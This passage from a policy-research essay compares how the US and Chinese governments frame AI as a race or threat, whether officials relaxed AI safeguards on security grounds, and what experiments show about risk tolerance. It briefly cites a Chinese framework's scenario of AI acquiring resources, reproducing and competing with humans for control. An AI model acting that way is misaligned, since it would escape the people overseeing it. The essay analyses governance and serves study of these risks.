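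A committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, wrote the more detailed September 2024 framework as non-binding guidance. The committee listed the risks of criminal misuse, leaks of state secrets, discrimination and false information. It also feared that AI could upset traditional ideas about work, childbirth and education, and so "challenge the traditional social order". Efforts to protect that order can easily become a way to protect the Party.

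The framework's list of risks ends with the possibility that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, reproduce and compete with humans for control. This is the clearest description of losing control of AI in the texts in the table, and it comes from technical officials rather than the top leadership. Because it comes last, after many everyday problems, it reads as a possibility to watch and not as an emergency. The framework is mostly risk-based, but it includes a complaint about foreign rivals, whose "malicious" blocking of AI supply chains it names as a danger.

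The most openly confrontational language comes from *100 Questions for Study and Guidance*, a guide that two Party publishing houses compiled to explain the plenum. In the translation by CSIS, a Washington think tank, the answer on supply chains says that the United States and other Western countries have escalated their "containment and suppression" of China. It calls for Chinese industry to keep running under a blockade and to provide "strategic support for victory in the contest among major powers", which requires Chinese control over chips, basic software and other key products.

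That passage names an adversary and describes an urgent danger, so it is threat-based. But it is about industry as a whole, and the measures are research funding and industrial policy. In another answer, the compilers told local officials not to rush into new industries or create bubbles, which fits poorly with a claim that the country is in mortal danger.

Xi sounded similar, though he named no adversary, when the Politburo met to study AI on 25 April 2025. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025) reports that he wanted China to use its system for mobilizing resources nationwide, become self-reliant and put practical uses first. In a passage translated by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, he talked about how to "seize the initiative and gain the advantage" in AI. Elsewhere in the speech he was more cautious and asked for laws, ethical criteria,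 early warnings and an emergency response system, according to the translation in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Xi used the phrase "emergency response" to ask for a way to deal with accidents, much as a government prepares for floods. English readers could wrongly take it to mean that an emergency had begun. National mobilization is also less exceptional than it sounds, because Chinese governments have long used it for large technical projects. The speech is mostly an economic programme with a request for safeguards.

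Later documents put even more emphasis on the economy. In 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" guidelines on spreading AI through the economy. According to OODA Loop's summary, they set targets of 70% penetration for intelligent applications by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets are for how widely people use AI, not for whether China has the most powerful model.

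The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues in this direction but adds a new goal. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* notes that the drafters called for "exploring pathways towards AGI development", and that no major national policy document had used the term since a brief mention at a Politburo session in 2023. The newsletter describes the wording as deliberately cautious, because "exploring pathways" sets no deadline and favours no single method. The Chinese term can also mean "general artificial intelligence", which need not refer to a machine that matches humans. The phrase is therefore poor evidence that the government has joined a race to superintelligence, and analysts disagree about whether it has.

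None of these texts contains a claim like Trump's "whoever wins AI wins". The answer in the study guide comes closest to a securitizing move by the strict 1998 standard, but even that answer does not say that China would cease to exist if it lost.

### Race language or growth and control?

Some analysts read this language as a sign of a race with the United States. Reuters' *Xi calls for AI self-reliance amid tariff war with United States* (2025) described the April speech as underlining the "strategic urgency" of closing the gap with the United States. Sinocism saw it as more bad news for the American chipmaker Nvidia, since a self-reliant China would buy fewer foreign chips. Zeng's work on ChatGPT supports this reading, because he found that fear of losing a strategic competition was one reason for China's response.

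Chinese scholars sometimes write about AI and power more directly than officials do. In an article translated in CSIS's *A Reshaped World?*, researchers at Huaqiao University wrote that leadership in AI would be pivotal to the global distribution of power because it brings productivity, influence over technical standards and control of information. They do not speak for the government, but their article shows that some people in China also see AI as a decisive competition.

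Other analysts mainly see a programme for growth under political control. Qiao-Franco and van Beek call China's approach "prudent but accommodative", one that clearly puts economic development first but includes safeguards against misuse and disorder. They quote Li Keqiang, who said as premier in 2018 that the government wanted to avoid imposing "a regulatory straitjacket right away" on new industries. An American politician could have said the same, but Li was not arguing that regulation would help a rival win.

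In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) also conclude that growth comes first, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. They found that DeepSeek's success in January 2025 made leaders more eager to spread AI through the economy, but also that people in China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks. They think Xi's April speech may reflect the influence of a group of experts who take those risks seriously.

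Zeng (2025), in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, found considerable admiration for American leadership in AI and more interest in catching up than in overtaking. The Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng draws a sharper contrast between the two countries in *China's AI Strategy*. He argues that Americans pursue AI like a quest for divine enlightenment, hoping for the moment when machines surpass people. He wants China to supply the world with cheap AI instead.

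These readings are partly compatible. A government can compete with a rival by trying to end its dependence on American chips without believing that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world. Chinese officials use the language of containment and struggle when they discuss chips, but their writing on how to use AI is mostly about productivity and order.

This distinction affects how much risk a government accepts. Leaders who mainly want factories and hospitals to use AI would gain little by rushing the most powerful models through safety tests, even if they fear the United States. In their published texts, Chinese leaders show little sign of thinking that a small lead in those models would be decisive.

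### What outsiders cannot see

These texts are a small part of what Chinese leaders say to one another. ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* reproduces a passage in which the Party admits that China still depends on others for key technologies, but the Party publishes such documents only after settling on their wording. ChinaTalk also says that Politburo study sessions usually last about two hours, and describes the April 2025 remarks as one of very few direct statements by Xi on AI. DigiChina's *Forum* notes that the fullest public account is a report by Xinhua, the state news agency. Foreign readers have no transcript, so they can't tell whether anyone disagreed or what Xi said about the United States in private.

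It is also hard to tell whether an audience in China accepted a claim. The United States Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws in a public vote, but China's legislature does not vote down the leadership's proposals, so failures are harder to see there. In its plans for 2023 and 2024, the State Council proposed to submit a draft AI law to the legislature. Qiao-Franco and van Beek report that the law then became a lower priority than more pressing economic problems. Outsiders can see that the law stalled, but not who opposed it or whether anyone argued that competition with the United States made it too risky.

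Military planning is even harder to observe. In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) studied official, military and academic writing and found a lively debate about how to use AI in war. The Chinese writers favoured ethical standards based on national sovereignty and stressed human control under the Party's leadership. They were also deliberately ambiguous, to leave room for both international cooperation and national security. A public promise to use military AI responsibly may therefore reveal little about which weapons the army is testing or how much risk its commanders accept.

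Censorship adds another distortion, because Chinese critics cannot freely challenge official claims about security. In November 2025, Xi led a Politburo session on controlling the internet. The summary in CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* concludes that the Party still worries about its hold on online debate, but that Xi sees AI more as a tool for keeping control than as a threat to it. If so, Zeng's account of officials' first reaction to ChatGPT may no longer describe how the leadership sees AI, and regime security may have become a reason to adopt it faster.

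The motives behind cautious statements are also uncertain. In February 2025, Chinese experts launched an association as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues believe that its leading members are sincerely worried about catastrophe, but that the government probably supports it mainly to gain a voice in international discussions. They found few signs that the association would test Chinese models itself.

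Official language also changes with the audience. The foreign ministry spoke to the world about shared benefits and avoided naming the United States, while Party publishers told members about American containment. Neither message is necessarily false, and the government may well want both to cooperate on AI safety and to win the contest over chips. Where the two messages conflict, the domestic texts are probably the better guide to policy, because Party members have to carry it out.

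## Have the two governments relaxed safeguards in the name of security?

American officials have weakened several AI safeguards since January 2025, often citing national security or the race with China. Chinese officials have mostly added restrictions. It is much harder to show that security framing caused these changes, or that any of them made a catastrophe more likely.

Evidence that the framing raised the risk a government accepts has to meet four conditions:

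- Officials removed or weakened a rule or review.
- They gave security as a reason.
- The rule helped to prevent catastrophic harm, such as nuclear war, a biological attack or loss of control of AI.
- No other motive explains the change better.

A speech about survival may not change any rules. Many AI rules deal with privacy or discrimination, and relaxing them has little effect on the chance of catastrophe. It is hardest to show that a government relaxed a safeguard because of security, since politicians who dislike regulation and companies that profit from its absence both have other reasons to cite security.

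The test is strict and can miss real cases, such as when officials waive a rule in secret or decline to adopt one they would have adopted in calmer times.

| Case | Safeguard removed | Security reason | Link to catastrophe | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI memo, January 2026 | Unknown, but a board can waive internal rules | Explicit | Possible, through military use | General push for faster procurement |
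| Pentagon dispute with Anthropic, 2026 | A supplier's limits on military use | Explicit, but one judge found it was a pretext | Possible, through autonomous weapons | Punishing a critic, controlling suppliers |
| Trump's memorandum on military and intelligence AI, June 2026 | Biden's rules for the same agencies | Explicit | Direct for a rule on nuclear weapons | Reversing a predecessor's policy |
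| Revocation of Biden's AI order, January 2025 | Reports on safety tests | Mixed with other reasons | Direct | Party ideology, lobbying |
| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | None directly | Mixed with other reasons | Weak for most of the laws | Party ideology, lobbying |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, February 2026 | A company's own promise | None from a government | Direct | Commercial rivalry |
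| Chinese travel limits, 2026 | None, since officials added a control | Explicit | Indirect | Keeping talent and trade secrets |

No case meets all four conditions.

### The Pentagon's January 2026 memo

The most explicit security reasoning is in a six-page memo from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, signed it on 9 January 2026. The memo covers how the armed forces buy, test and use AI, but not how companies train frontier models, so it does not directly affect the risk that a new system escapes control while its developer is still building it.

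Hegseth described military AI as a race that would last for the foreseeable future, and concluded that "speed wins". He told staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also wanted them to approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war".

Hegseth compared two dangers, as governments do when they accept a risk, but he gave no estimate of either and named no exceptions. A tester who finds a serious flaw can't use his rule to decide whether it is bad enough to stop a system, because he decided which danger was greater before anyone had looked for flaws.

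It is not certain which risk Hegseth meant. Alignment has a technical meaning in AI research, but officials also use the word for agreement between offices. His sentence falls between a remark about measuring adoption rates and an order to track deployment speed, and nothing near it concerns how models behave. He may have meant only that offices should act before they all agree. Even if so, the order to think as if at war applies to safety checks, because he listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the obstacles to remove.

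The memo has four practical measures that affect safeguards. One is a monthly Barrier Removal Board, run by the department's research and engineering chief, which can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules the department set itself rather than those Congress wrote into law. Hegseth's list of obstacles includes testing, contracting, hiring, data sharing and "Authorizations to Operate", the formal approvals that let a system run on military networks. The board cannot waive the operational testing that Congress requires for major weapons programmes, but a planning tool licensed from a software company may well fall outside that requirement.

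In a speech three days later, Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He was classing the work of testers, who normally look for operational risks, as an operational risk itself.

He also set a 30-day target for putting the latest AI models into use after their public release, and made meeting it a "primary procurement criterion". The target does not cancel any test, and officials could meet it by testing a model before its release if the company gave them early access. The model would already be on sale to the public, so deploying it quickly would add only the dangers of military use. These could still be large, since one of the memo's seven priority projects is to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from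 campaign planning to kill chain execution".

In his memo, Hegseth gave the department 180 days to put the phrase "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so that suppliers could not forbid a use that the law allows. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's alert for contractors, describes the memo as one of three that Hegseth issued that day to set a "wartime-speed" agenda.

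The department will also speed up special initiatives described in a classified annex. Outsiders cannot know whether these involve more dangerous uses of AI or come with stricter tests.

### What changed in practice

The department does not appear to have published a list of the rules its board has waived. In August, Kane and Chaudhry (2026), who support faster adoption, credited the Pentagon in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* with clearing away internal barriers that were "long overdue for removal", but they named no waivers. Without the list, nobody outside the department can tell whether the board has removed useless rules or important tests.

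They are more worried about checks the department never set up. In May it raised the number of companies whose frontier models could run on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff, facilities or legal capacity. If each of the eight companies released four important models a year, evaluators would receive 32 a year, or about one every eleven days, and have 30 days to evaluate each. Kane and Chaudhry argue that a generative model needs repeated testing because, unlike older military software, it changes often and does many tasks. They also warn that fluent, precise recommendations can make operators too trusting.

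Kane and Chaudhry report that in the 2026 campaign against Iran, American commanders used Anthropic's model Claude, through a targeting platform called Maven, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Targeting mistakes at that pace could kill many people. A catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war would need a further step, such as a strike on the wrong target that drew in another nuclear power.

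The Pentagon office that has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Oliverio (2026) reports this finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Hegseth had signed his memo only weeks earlier, so it probably did not cause most of the vacancies, but they meant that oversight was weak during the push for speed.

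Hegseth wanted first demonstrations of the priority projects within six months, but Kane and Chaudhry say the department missed that July deadline, so his order to hurry is poor evidence of how fast the work went.

Some later Pentagon rules were cautious. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes instructions that took effect in September. Programmers must treat code written by AI as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change that affects security or safety. Congress may also limit the board, which cannot waive duties written into law. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* notes that the armed services committees of both houses put provisions on AI governance and model assessment into their versions of the 2026 defence bill.

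The January memo clearly gives a security reason. It may be linked to catastrophe, but only indirectly. There is no public evidence that a safeguard was removed, because the power to waive rules is public but any use of it is not.

A good rival explanation is that Hegseth wants faster procurement in general, whether or not the technology is AI. He applies much the same logic to other equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 directive on drone defences, in which he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. He also told services not to repeat one another's safety reviews unless a change had created new risk. Because his reasons for speed are still military, this is stronger evidence against the claim that the AI race changed his view of risk than against the claim that security thinking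 did.

The Department of Homeland Security made a similar change without using wartime language. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the department revised its AI policy in 2026 to let its chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, including bans on particular uses. The officer must document the reasons and stay within the law. The department said its purpose was to advance innovation and governance while managing risk. Officials can evidently give themselves broad powers to waive AI rules without claiming an emergency.

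### The fight over "any lawful use"

The dispute with Anthropic began before Hegseth's memo. According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department started using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy and demanded in September that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human control.

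The memo made the demand general policy. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept it. Amodei refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March his chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from a little-known website, takes these dates from a court opinion.

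Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its technology (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). Biden had used the same emergency law to impose checks on AI companies, whereas Hegseth was using it to threaten a company over its own safeguards.

Reuters' *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026) describes an internal Pentagon memo in which Davies allowed exemptions from the phaseout "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", for missions that had no viable alternative. Units that wanted an exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Davies also told officials to remove Claude first from critical systems such as nuclear weapons and missile defence.

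Two courts then reached different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, blocked one of the two designations, which Hegseth had made under a military procurement statute. She called the government's measures "illegal and baseless" and wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she thought the threat to compel Anthropic's help showed that Hegseth did not really see the company as a saboteur. The government had also kept discussing sensitive uses of Anthropic's Mythos model. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) adds that Lin found the Pentagon had misunderstood how the technology worked, a mistake Anthropic could have corrected if officials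 had given it a chance to respond.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 supply chain security law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered necessary. *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but held that the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California judge's conclusions, because a company could be a security risk under this law without having a bad motive.

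The case was still open in late November. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government asked the full court on 18 November not to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the court will probably do so, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

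According to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, a think tank aligned with Trump supported the Pentagon by citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier AI poses to the world. Warnings that AI endangers humanity can thus become a reason to give the military more control over AI.

The dispute provides better evidence than the memo does that officials tried to remove a particular safeguard. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare could reduce the risk of catastrophe, because autonomous weapons might escalate a crisis faster than leaders could stop it. Its ban on mass surveillance is less relevant to that risk because it mainly protects freedom.

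But the removed safeguard was a private one, and a government can have good reasons to refuse it. An elected government may not want a company's executives deciding what the army can do, and the Pentagon also feared that a supplier could change or disable a tool that soldiers depend on. Lin found retaliation, which is another explanation and has little to do with danger from abroad. This does not rule out the security motive, because officials can both fear losing a tool and want to punish the company that withholds it.

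Commercial competition also weakened the limits. By May, the Pentagon had seven other companies to choose from, so a supplier that kept restrictions could lose work to those that did not. Anthropic's Pentagon contract alone was worth up to $200 million.

### Trump's June 2026 memorandum

Under an "any lawful use" clause, the main limits on military AI are the law and the government's own policy. No American statute bans fully autonomous weapons, so the main limit on them is Pentagon Directive 3000.09. It requires commanders and operators to keep appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and it requires senior officials to review some weapons.

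On 5 June, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), in which he ordered an update of that directive within 90 days but did not say that it should become looser. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026), the update could radically change how the United States uses AI in war. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since.

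Trump also rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security "and associated guidance". That guidance included a framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove human control over steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Few AI rules are more directly linked to catastrophe. Rescinding it may have little practical effect, because Congress wrote a similar principle into the defence act it passed in December 2024, and a president cannot rescind a statute. But a statement of principle is easier to work around than a ban, so the framework still added protection.

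Trump gave security reasons. He wrote that earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, while rivals used it "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He wanted a "decisive and enduring AI advantage".

Trump did not order agencies to adopt AI without checks. He wanted reliable, controllable systems, and he required common test methods and a risk management strategy within 120 days, as well as a plan that would include a range for testing AI. Kane and Chaudhry object that he put no office in charge of this assurance work and directed no money to it. They also say the memorandum sets a one-month deadline for new models, but that target comes from Hegseth's memo. Trump wrote only that models should be available "without delay".

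Others disagree about how much weight to give the safeguards. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) argues that the priority has shifted from governance to speed of adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says that Trump only pays lip service to constitutional rights. A Chinese commentary, Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), pairs the memorandum with an order Trump had signed three days earlier, which set up voluntary assessments of the most capable models' cyber abilities. If the two belong together, the administration was loosening some controls while building others.

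Trump also told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policy. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year but must report each one to the White House in writing within 30 days. A classified annex was due by September, so the public can see much of what Trump rescinded but only part of what replaces it.

This memorandum comes closer to meeting the test than Hegseth's does, because it lists the rules it removes, including one on nuclear weapons. The main alternative explanation is that Trump was replacing Biden's policies, as he has done in fields where nobody talks about a race. Without seeing the new rules, we can't know whether officials now accept more risk.

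### Biden's order and the reports on safety tests

An executive order directs federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it with a signature. It binds companies only where Congress has already given the president power over them, as the Defense Production Act did for the reports that Biden required in October 2023.

The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required developers of the most powerful models to report every quarter on their plans and test results. Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal on his first day back in office, before the department had finished the rule. The revocation did not automatically cancel rules that agencies had already completed. Three days after the revocation, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American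 AI dominance.

This safeguard was directly linked to catastrophe because it required developers to tell the government what they had found in tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons. It was weak, however, because developers did not need permission to release a model. Its loss therefore mostly raised unexamined risk, since officials would know less about the dangers they were accepting.

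Security was only one of the reasons Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The White House claimed that the order's requirements threatened American technological leadership. But the Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal the order, on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Trump also revoked dozens of Biden's other orders on the same day, on subjects from climate to immigration. Since Republicans already opposed the AI order for ideological reasons, Trump would probably have revoked it without any talk of China.

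Technology companies also had an interest in fewer rules, but their lobbying explains this decision less well. Their submissions on the Action Plan came after the revocation, so they could have influenced only what followed, though companies may well have lobbied privately before the election.

### Federal pressure on state laws

Lobbying explains the December 2025 order against state AI laws better than security concerns do, because Google and OpenAI had both argued against such laws earlier that year.

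Trump's order did not repeal any state law. Each one remains in force unless a court blocks it, Congress overrides it or the state backs down. If a legislature weakened a bill to keep the broadband money that the order put at risk, that would be good evidence that the order had removed a safeguard, though the money would explain the choice better than fear of China would.

Most of the laws at risk also have little to do with catastrophe. Colorado's act, which Trump singled out, concerns discrimination by systems that help make decisions on matters such as jobs and loans. California's 2025 law on frontier AI is much more relevant, because it requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. If a federal lawsuit struck it down on the ground that the country had to win the AI race, three of the four conditions would hold, but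 ideology and lobbying would still be serious alternative explanations.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Companies also drop safeguards for competitive reasons, without any government asking them to. Since 2023 Anthropic had promised to pause the development of more powerful models if its safeguards were not good enough. In February 2026 it rewrote this policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

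This case is more closely linked to catastrophe than Hegseth's memo, because the pledge applied to building frontier models. Commercial rivalry is the simplest explanation, since a company that stops while others carry on loses customers, staff and investors. The company's reasoning also resembles that of a government that expects its rivals to be careless.

Pressure from the Pentagon is unlikely to explain the new policy, although it took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. The Pentagon was demanding freedom to use Claude, not an end to pauses in development, and two days later Anthropic refused. It would hardly have rejected Hegseth's main request if it had just rewritten its safety policy to please him.

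The race narrative may still have influenced Anthropic, which has publicly supported American leadership in AI. But the change shows that competition can weaken a safeguard without a securitizing move. If officials talk about winning a race and then relax a rule, an observer should first ask whether they would have relaxed it anyway for commercial reasons, as Anthropic probably did.

### China's added controls

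China's recent security measures mostly restrict people and information. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that top AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad (*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, The Straits Times). China had long limited travel by nuclear scientists and executives of state firms, but applying these limits to private companies was new. Some AI engineers at those companies had previously only had to report their travel plans. Officials chose people based on their importance to the country, not just their rank.

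By September, the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), another Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. Officials considered these executives' work vital to state security.

China's new rules on leaving and entering the country took effect on 15 September. Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) reports that they let the government stop citizens it considers a potential threat to national technology security. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026) describes a narrower power, aimed at people whose illegal activities threaten national or industrial security. Under Reuters' description, but not ABC's, the government could stop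 an engineer who has broken no law but knows a great deal about sensitive technology.

China has also widened its secrecy laws. A revised counter-espionage law, in effect since July 2023, covers documents and data related to national security as well as formal state secrets. In 2024 a revision of the state secrets law added protection for "work secrets", which are less sensitive but could still cause harm if they leaked. Neither law is specific to AI, so they don't show that officials treat AI as an emergency.

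These measures were taken for security reasons, but they relax no safeguard. They could reduce danger by making it harder for a powerful model to leak. They could also increase unexamined risk, because engineers who cannot travel freely have fewer chances to compare safety problems with foreign colleagues, and fear of the secrecy laws may discourage them from reporting a flaw.

Economic motives explain much of this. Officials began to worry more about losing talent after Meta bought Manus, an AI firm that had moved from China to Singapore, for $2 billion. Beijing told Meta to undo the deal and, according to the Financial Times, barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China. Bloomberg's sources said the travel limits were not necessarily connected to Manus, but that preventing technology leaks was a main aim. A government trying to catch up would want to keep its best engineers even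 if it did not fear for its survival.

China has relaxed AI rules, but apparently for economic growth rather than security. In July 2023 the internet regulator issued final rules on generative AI that were looser than its April draft. The draft had made developers responsible for ensuring that their training data was accurate, while the final rules asked them to take effective steps to make it more accurate. The final rules also exempted systems that companies do not offer to the public, but kept the checks on political content. The exemption could matter for catastrophe, because a company can build a dangerous model without ever offering it to the public, but officials gave no sign that they added the exemption to win an AI race.

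China's stalled AI law is an even weaker example of relaxed safeguards, since the government never adopted it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the country's army or secret programmes have dropped any tests, because the government publishes neither the tests nor the waivers.

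## Do people tolerate more danger when AI is described as a race or a threat?

No published experiment appears to have tested this directly. A direct test would tell only some participants that AI is a race against a rival, then ask all of them what chance of catastrophe they would accept. The nearest evidence comes from older work on how people gamble, a few experiments on related questions, and many polls. It suggests that mentioning a rival increases support for AI weapons, but that most Americans still want safety rules even if the rules slow the country down.

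These studies measure three attitudes that writers often confuse: support for more government investment in AI, opposition to regulating it, and willingness to accept a stated chance of disaster. Only the third is acceptance of risk. A voter can want a bigger budget for military AI and still want every system tested for a year. Another may oppose regulation because he thinks AI is harmless, which does not show how much danger he would accept if he thought it was dangerous.

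### Losses, fear and anger

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 and a programme with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody, and 72% took the certain option. A second group read the same choice in terms of deaths. Under one programme 400 people would certainly die, and under the other there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% took the gamble.

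The result held up when Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with 36 groups and more than 6,000 people for *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, but the effect was roughly half the original size.

People who describe AI as a race often talk about losses. Trump says America is ahead and must stay ahead, which makes any other outcome a loss. If this works like the disease problem, a dangerous programme that might keep the lead will look better than a safe one that gives it up. But every option in the disease problem saved 200 people on average, so the students' choices do not show how much extra danger people would accept to avoid a loss. Tversky and Kahneman also thought people give small probabilities too much weight, which could make a 1% chance of extinction more frightening and a government more careful.

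The effect of describing AI as a race or a threat may also depend on which emotions the description provokes. In late 2001, Jennifer Lerner and three colleagues prompted some people in a sample of 973 Americans to feel afraid about the September 11 attacks and others to feel angry. Their paper, *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003), reports that fear raised people's estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite. A speech that names an enemy may provoke both emotions. The effect of fear also depends on what people fear, because someone afraid of China might think that building AI faster is the precaution.

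Unlike the people in these studies, heads of government have advisers and time, answer for the result, and are not given exact probabilities. Experience in office does not seem to remove the bias, however. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018) gave similar problems to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and found that the wording strongly affected their choices too, though the choices were still hypothetical. It seems reasonable to expect the same effect in leaders, but not to assume that it is as large as in classroom experiments.

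### The arms-race messages of 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the best-known experiment on messages about an AI race in June 2018 and published it in 2019. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Center for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford. Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned them to four groups, one of which read no further message.

The other three groups each read a short news article. One quoted a National Security Council official and argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that the arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Everyone then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, "even if doing so may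 exacerbate the AI arms race". The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages.

Only the Musk article made a clear difference. It lowered agreement with military investment by 27%, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, which does not specify the scale of the percentage. The call to stay ahead of China did not significantly change answers to either statement.

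This is weak evidence that race language has no effect, because all four groups, even the one given no article, first read that "an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. The experiment therefore measured only the effect of a further message. The articles also quoted different people, so some of the effect may be due to Musk. Respondents generally agreed weakly with both statements, and many saw no conflict between arming and cooperating. The survey is more than eight years old and predates ChatGPT.

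### Experiments since 2025

The newest experiment puts people into a race instead of describing one to them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online participants, each playing a company, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half and earned them more immediately. The game lasted nine rounds on average, and the player who had gone further won 100 points, which tied players split.

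A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The players therefore knew the size of the danger, which is rare in this research.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and those who liked risk in a separate test were no more likely to choose it. In a later exploratory analysis, the pair found that players copied each other. For someone who was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

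The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played Safe, the one who was ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that the associations they found do not show cause and effect.

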